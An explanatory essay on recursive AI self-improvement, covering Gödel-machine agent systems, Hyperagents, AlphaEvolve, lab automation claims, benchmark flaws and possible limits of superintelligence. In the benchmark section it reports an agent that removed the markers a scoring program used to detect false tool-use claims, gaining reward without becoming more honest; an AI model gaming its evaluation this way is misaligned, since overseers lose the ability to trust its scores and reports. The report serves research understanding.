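Several groups have since changed how such a system chooses what to modify. An earlier system, SICA, took the simplest approach. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent with the best test results makes the next change. The fourth row of the table shows the score of a system that imitates this rule. Its lower score suggests that always building on the current best agent can stall further improvement.

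The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from a Saudi university, judges an agent by the pooled results of its whole family, because a good agent doesn't always have good descendants. Suppose agent A has solved six of its ten tasks, but its descendants have solved only 30 of 90. Agent B has solved four of ten, and its descendants 55 of 90. A has the better individual score, but B is more likely to be the next parent because its family has solved 59 of 100 tasks and A's only 36. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, the system's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, anyone who knew the true value of every family could match a Gödel machine without having to prove anything. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from a limited number of tests.

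Self-improvement also depends on the evidence an agent gets about its mistakes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the family-based selection and gave agents more to compare. Earlier systems showed an agent one failed task at a time. In the new system, an agent may also see its own work on two different tasks, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from bad luck, or see how an agent from another family handled a task it failed itself. These comparisons use records the system already has, so they need no extra tests.

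Changes to the agent code raised the Polyglot score of the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3%, the largest gain of the group, although the model did not change. This suggests that the original code had kept the model from using much of its ability. The improved code scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scores this high leave almost no room for further gains on that test.

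Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with a simple mathematical model. An agent has a fixed number of parts, each either right or wrong, and it solves a task only if all the parts the task needs are right. If there are 20 parts and each task needs three, an agent with ten wrong parts solves about 12.5% of its tasks. Repairing one part raises this to 16.6%, a gain of four points, while repairing the last wrong part raises it from 86% to 100%, a gain of 14. The gains grow even if the agent gets no better at making repairs, so a score that rises faster for a while doesn't prove that self-improvement is speeding up. Progress in this model also has to end once every part is right.

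Other systems differ in which of their parts can change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while it works on a task. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Dream-RSI replays its past discoveries to improve how it explores, but leaves the underlying coding agent unchanged. The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators as well as its agents, but changes the evaluators only at set intervals so that the standard isn't constantly shifting.

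### Letting the system improve its improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the fact that its agents do programming tasks and that modifying an agent is also a programming task, so getting better at one helps with the other. An agent that got better at reviewing research papers would not necessarily get better at rewriting code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this dependence by making the part that modifies agents editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that changes both parts. The language model, tasks, scoring and number of rounds stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parent agents in the main experiments.

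The new system did about as well as its predecessor on Polyglot, where its score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. It was much better at other work. It learned to predict with 71% accuracy whether conferences had accepted papers, compared with 63% for a reviewer that people had designed. It also wrote its own tools to track its progress, including a memory in which it recorded that a recent change had "over-corrected" its paper reviews, so that it now accepted 94% of papers.

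The most important experiment tested whether such habits help with an unfamiliar task. The researchers had hyperagents that had practised on paper review and robotics produce an agent to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that makes changes, so it couldn't improve further during the test, and gave it 50 rounds to produce the grader.

| What the researchers carried over | Gain in grading accuracy |
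|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Only the part that solves tasks | 10 points |
| Only the part that makes changes | 62 points |
| Both parts | 63 points |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a system has improved its ability to improve, but the size of the effect may be misleading. The starting agents scored zero because they gave answers in the wrong format, not because the model knew no mathematics. Some of the 62 points may come from knowing how to fix a format, which is useful but can be learned only once.

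A longer experiment supports that reading. The researchers let experienced and inexperienced hyperagents work on the grading task for 200 rounds, this time with full freedom to modify themselves. The experienced ones reached 64% and the inexperienced ones 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. If earlier gains had kept enlarging later ones, the experienced group should have extended its head start, but the inexperienced group caught up. The experienced group's 64% was also almost the same as the 63% that experienced hyperagents had reached in 50 rounds with the modifying part frozen.

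Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. They suggest that gains are harder to make at higher scores, which may explain why the two groups ended so close together. A task that left more room for scores to rise would be a better test.

### Problems with the tests

SWE-bench has serious faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks, out of 500, that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a perfect programmer who didn't cheat might score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

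These faults matter less for the Darwin Gödel Machine than for a ranking of models, because it used the same model before and after its code changed. Any answers the model had memorised were available from the start, though better agent code might still have helped it use them. Polyglot has a similar weakness, since its exercises come from a public website for learning to program.

The experiment also had a possible leak, because the model that proposed new features could see the hidden tests for the task an agent had failed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues looked through the changes and found no sign that agents had stored answers. Stored answers to SWE-bench problems also couldn't explain why the code that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the starting agent.

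An agent did cheat in a side experiment described by Sakana AI, a company that took part in the work. The experiment rewarded agents for not falsely claiming to have used a tool. This agent removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims, so it scored well without becoming more honest, a trick similar to the one Eurisko's heuristic used.

### An AI that sped up its own model's training

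None of the systems so far changes its underlying language model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of programs, uses Google's Gemini models to suggest changes to them, and scores the results automatically. People choose the problem and write the scoring program. AlphaEvolve had a small effect on the training of its own successor.

One of those problems was to speed up the code Google uses to multiply large tables of numbers when training Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the tables into blocks, which made the code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The code must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, which fits rwallace's remark that a better algorithm usually speeds up a small part of a larger job.

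The loop is real but weak. Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models, but if each new version cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 versions, and AlphaEvolve's developers said that each turn of the loop took months. Faster training also doesn't by itself make the next model better at finding savings. It helps only if Google uses the saved computing to train a better model or do more research.

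### Inside the laboratories

AI companies now use their models for much more of the work of developing new models than they did before. Most of the evidence for this comes from the companies themselves, which have an interest in how it looks.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of research, because a model can write a lot of code without helping to find a better idea. According to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Anthropic's developers also still check the code line by line, because Claude's code too often doesn't work.

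In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any error in how Claude rates its own work would affect the estimate.

Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with the 26%. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest as fast as before, the whole would take three-quarters of the time, and research would go only a third faster. The finding doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration, but it does show that AI can take over a large share of the work without a jump in the pace of progress.

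The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. But more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's data as showing flat performance on its real research tasks in 2026. OpenAI and Naam could both be right, since a system can be good enough to count as an intern without improving. However, one company's internal tasks are limited evidence for either conclusion.

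Outsiders have run fewer tests. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, but the agents failed at judging what makes good research, a skill that coding benchmarks barely test.

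Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, sees the same weakness. He told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification." If an AI can't tell whether its new version is better, it may stop improving after one round. The strongest results so far fit this view, since they come from tasks that a program can score.

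Schlak reports that no AI can yet make a complete and improved copy of itself. Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, gives self-improving AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five, but he also co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such a system.

### Has rwallace's prediction held?

No published result shows a closed loop with sustained faster-than-exponential improvement, so rwallace's prediction has not been refuted. Most of the loops achieved less than it allowed for. The self-compiling compiler stopped after one gain, and Eurisko stopped making discoveries. Zhang and colleagues reviewed introspection in language models and found that most loops without human help level off quickly. In one method, a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, but they stop improving after a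 few rounds.

The same review concludes that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. I think the experiments justify the slightly stronger claim that earlier gains made later gains larger in two cases, though only for a while and only on small tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's later agents produced more working offspring, and experienced hyperagents could improve an agent for a task they had never seen.

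However, the prediction hasn't been rigorously tested. These experiments measured success as a percentage, and a score of 50% can double only once, so they couldn't have shown long exponential growth or anything faster. The runs were short, and the agents had to use the same language model throughout. The loops were also mostly open, whereas rwallace's claim was about closed loops.

In a harder test, a system would improve its model as well as its agent code, and researchers would record how much effort each equal gain took. If the tenth gain took less effort than the first, with the same people and chips, the loop would be speeding up. The laboratories come closest to this, but their staff and computing power have been growing too, so it is hard to tell how much of their progress comes from the loop.

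## How far above humans could the process reach?

How far self-improvement could go is a separate question from how fast it runs. In draughts, for example, there is a limit to how well anyone can play. Programs took about 38 years to get from beginner level to the level of the world champion, according to the dates in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. Thirteen years later, in 2007, researchers worked out a way to play that guarantees at least a draw from the starting position. A program can still get better at beating players who make mistakes, but it will never do better than a draw against perfect play, however fast it learns.

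Nobody knows the upper limit for thinking in general. According to one argument, humans have already reached it in the respect that matters most.

### The universality argument

XiXiDu made this argument too, and the physicist David Deutsch has defended a well-known version of it. It starts from the fact that a simple computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that a supercomputer can. A person with pencil and paper can also work through any program, while a chimpanzee can't. On this view, our ancestors crossed a threshold when they became capable of abstract reasoning, because a mind that can reason abstractly can in principle follow any other mind's reasoning. A species can cross that threshold only once. An AI might think faster, remember more and make fewer mistakes, but it would have no ideas that were permanently out of our reach.

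The ordinary notation for whole numbers can express all of them, but it can't express one half, and people who had never thought of fractions wouldn't notice the gap. Humans might likewise be able to express everything they can conceive and still be missing something. This is only a possibility, and the history of mathematics is some evidence against it, since people did think of fractions and then extended their notation.

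Being able to carry out a computation in principle is also very different from being able to do it in practice. A person who did one step a second would need more than 31,000 years to reproduce one second of work by a chip that does a trillion steps a second. And a person who carried out a chess program by hand could beat a grandmaster without understanding why any of the moves were good. Writing things down makes up for a poor memory, but it's unclear whether anyone can understand an idea with too many parts to hold in mind at once.

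### Following a result and finding it

The universality argument is about whether people can follow ideas, which can take much less time than finding them. A student can learn general relativity in a university course, though Albert Einstein needed about eight years to find it. If an AI found in a month what people would take a thousand years to find, people might be able to follow every step and still have no hope of catching up.

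Recent mathematics offers evidence that AI has a growing advantage in discovery, but not that it has ideas people can't follow. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists work that AI has produced, including a proof about the equations of fluid motion and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Many of the manuscripts come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. People can check the results that the AI found.

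People already differ greatly in intellectual output. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one person scored 100. AI Impacts adds that it isn't clear how much of such differences comes from general ability and how much from learning or other skills.

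Towards Keeperhood (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from Einstein's example in *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*. The post argues that Einstein was only a bit better than the other leading physicists at reasoning and seeing deep connections, yet accomplished much more, and that his brain didn't need three times as much training as a normal professor's. If AI is similar, a small improvement near Einstein's level could bring a large gain in discoveries.

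The example may exaggerate the gain, because scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. A physicist who would have found the same theory two years later gets almost none. A small difference in ability can therefore produce a large difference in fame while bringing the discovery forward by only a couple of years. To know how far a slightly better AI would advance science, we'd need to know how long everyone else would have taken to make the same discoveries.

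### Is the human range narrow?

Yudkowsky has argued that the gap in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on any scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. The usual reasoning, set out in AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, is that the slowest and sharpest people have almost identical brains, so the human range must be narrow, and AI will cross it so quickly that it will be superhuman before anyone notices that it is nearly human.

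AI Impacts rejects this reasoning, partly because random mutations can make an animal much worse at something without changing its basic design. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to build or that adding a random part would improve it. Runners' bodies also have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

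Games provide a direct test of whether the human range is narrow, because if it were, programs should have passed through it quickly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first beginner-level program to 1957 and the first with a higher rating than any human to 2006. Grace (2020) did the same for Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, and Korzekwa (2020) did so for the computer game *StarCraft*.

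| Game | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| *StarCraft* | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |

The last row is the least certain. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional, which suggests it played at a high professional level but doesn't prove it was better than every human. The comparison also depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than a person can.

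Chess programs kept improving after they passed people. Their best rating rose by about 43 points a year before 2006 and about 47 a year from then until 2020, when it reached 3558. The highest human rating by then was 2882. Computers and people are rated in separate pools, so the comparison is rough, but progress doesn't seem to have jumped or stalled at the human level.

*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) says this record is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's argument, despite its common-sense appeal. The record is evidence against his argument, but imperfect evidence, because the gap between a beginner and a champion includes decades of practice as well as differences between brains. If everyone trained as hard as champions do, the human range in Go would probably be much smaller, and programs would have crossed it faster.

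AI has moved through the range of human performance faster on more general tests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026 the leading systems outscored experts on a growing set of well-defined tasks, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and medical diagnosis in a structured format.

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* puts people and models on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch index. By its estimates, the best models passed the average person in December 2022, well-educated non-specialists in February 2024 and specialists in May 2025. If the trend continues, they will pass top performers, such as Olympiad gold medallists, around October 2027.

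That would take AI through the range in under five years, about 7% of the seventy years since AI research began, which could support the view that the range is narrow. But the upper part of the range wasn't especially small. On this scale, specialists are 1.99 points above average people, and top performers are another 1.99 points above specialists.

The human figures are based on only two to four test results for most groups. The Lab also left out eight tests that are easy for people but were designed to be hard for AI. When those tests were included, average people were rated more capable than specialists, because researchers had mostly given specialists the hard tests.

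The evidence suggests that the range of human ability is wide enough for AI to take years to cross it. This makes an overnight jump from below the average person to above every expert less likely, at least if progress continues as it has so far. The evidence doesn't indicate how far intelligence could exceed Einstein's.

### Speed, copies and better thinking

An AI could get ahead of people by thinking faster, running as many copies, or thinking better. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a century of human thinking in a year, but its research wouldn't go 100 times as fast, because it would still have to wait for experiments.

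The biggest difference between AI and people is that AI can be copied. Training one new scientist takes decades, but a company can copy a trained AI, along with everything it has learned, as many times as its computers allow. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AIs the world can run could grow about 25-fold a year.

How much a group of copies achieves depends on how different they are. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of finding the idea that solves a problem. If the chances are independent, at least one of a thousand copies will almost certainly find it, but if all the copies have the same blind spot, a thousand do no better than one. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of similar models can gain by working together. Human organisations benefit from specialists with different training, and developers could likewise train copies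 in different fields.

Better thinking would mean having ideas that neither more time nor more copies would produce. One possible obstacle is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. AI learns mostly from human writing, so it might only be able to recombine human concepts. They imagine training one of today's models on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would work out general relativity.

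They are probably right, but no person made that step alone either. People needed more than two centuries after Newton, new mathematics and many experiments. A fairer test would give the same task to a large group of AIs that could run experiments and build on each other's work. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a group might far exceed human ability even if the barrier kept each member near human level.

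Running faster and in many copies could be enough to give AI the kind of power over people that people have over chimpanzees. It wouldn't give AI a new kind of ability, because people could still follow the results given enough time. Only better thinking could produce results that people could never follow, and even that would be impossible if the universality argument is right.

It is harder to say whether AI could make an equally large gain from an equally small change. A new algorithm that made every AI a hundred times as effective on the same chips would be a good candidate, but running a hundred times as many copies would take a hundred times as many chips, so the change would be as large as the gain.

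### Where might it stop?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated in 2025 how much progress a software-driven explosion could compress into a short time, assuming that AI does all the research on AI software and the supply of chips stays fixed. They guessed there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress means what AI has recently gained in a year from better software and more computing power together.

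These figures depend on three inputs. Davidson and Houlden assumed that automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, that the returns to research, r, would be between 0.4 and 3.6, and that software could improve by another 6 to 16 years' worth of progress before it hit its limits. If only six years' worth of progress remains, AI can't make ten years' worth on the same chips, however fast it goes.

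The ceiling is the weakest of the three estimates. It comes partly from asking people how much more efficient software could become than the human brain, and Davidson and Houlden call it especially speculative. A wider range for the ceiling would make both much larger and much smaller explosions more likely.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. Cheaper chips contribute a factor of about 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. At that rate, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten. Without new chips, the whole ten-billionfold increase would have to come from better software, and nobody has shown whether software can become that much more efficient.

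There is also a theoretical ceiling. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the report, devised an idealised agent called AIXI. It considers every possible explanation of its observations that a computer could simulate, gives simpler explanations more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter and Shane Legg, another co-author, proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's average success at all tasks a computer could simulate, with more weight for simpler tasks. No agent can score higher than AIXI on that measure. But no computer can run AIXI, and the proof doesn't show how far above a human AIXI would score.

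Physics sets limits too. Signals can't travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a drug trial can't finish before patients' bodies have had time to respond. Genewein and colleagues warn that such limits rarely settle whether a particular achievement, such as a cure for ageing, is possible. For example, perfect chess would require an impossibly large search, but programs play far better than people without doing that search.

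One definition of superintelligence is a system that reliably does better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that finishes in at most a tenth of the time. With 10,000 experts, the AI would have to do more in one year than people could in 100,000 person-years of work. An AI could meet that definition through speed and numbers, without having any ideas that people couldn't follow.

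Genewein and colleagues see four routes from human-level AI to a system like that: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithms, large groups of AIs, and recursive self-improvement. Progress on one can help the others. They think AI is unlikely to plateau near the human level, at least if groups of AIs count. Their case is strongest for groups, because running more copies requires only enough chips and electricity, not a new discovery.

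The report expresses less certainty about self-improvement, which could stall or accelerate sharply. One difficulty is testing, because people can't supply better answers for comparison once AI exceeds the human level. The report also says that a shortage of training data, rising costs or a deliberate slowdown by governments could hold AI back, but it leaves open how large each effect would be.

### What would 140 points mean?

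The Epoch index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If an explosion packed ten years of progress into one, the index would rise by about 140 points in that year, from 167 to 307. That is more than three times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, which was about 41 points over three and a half years.

This number of points can't be compared with the difference between chimpanzees and humans, because the size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by fixing the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to the website Globaia. If Epoch had chosen 13 and 15, the same ten years of progress would come to 14 points instead of 140.

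The existing tests can't place chimpanzees on the scale. A chimpanzee and a pigeon would both do no better than chance on a multiple-choice physics exam, so the exam couldn't distinguish between them. It also couldn't distinguish between two systems that answer every question correctly, even if one is far more capable. Measuring a score of 307 would require much harder tests, and according to Genewein and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of general ability beyond the human level.

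Human scores are a better measure, but they don't solve the problem. On the trend that General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used, the best models take just under five years to go from the average person's level to that of the top performers, so ten years of progress would cover about twice that distance. That would be a very large lead on tests that people wrote and know how to mark, but it wouldn't show whether AI had gained abilities that humans lack. Similarly, if a chimpanzee beat the average chimpanzee at memory and tool use by twice as much as any other ever had, nobody could infer from those scores whether it could learn to read.
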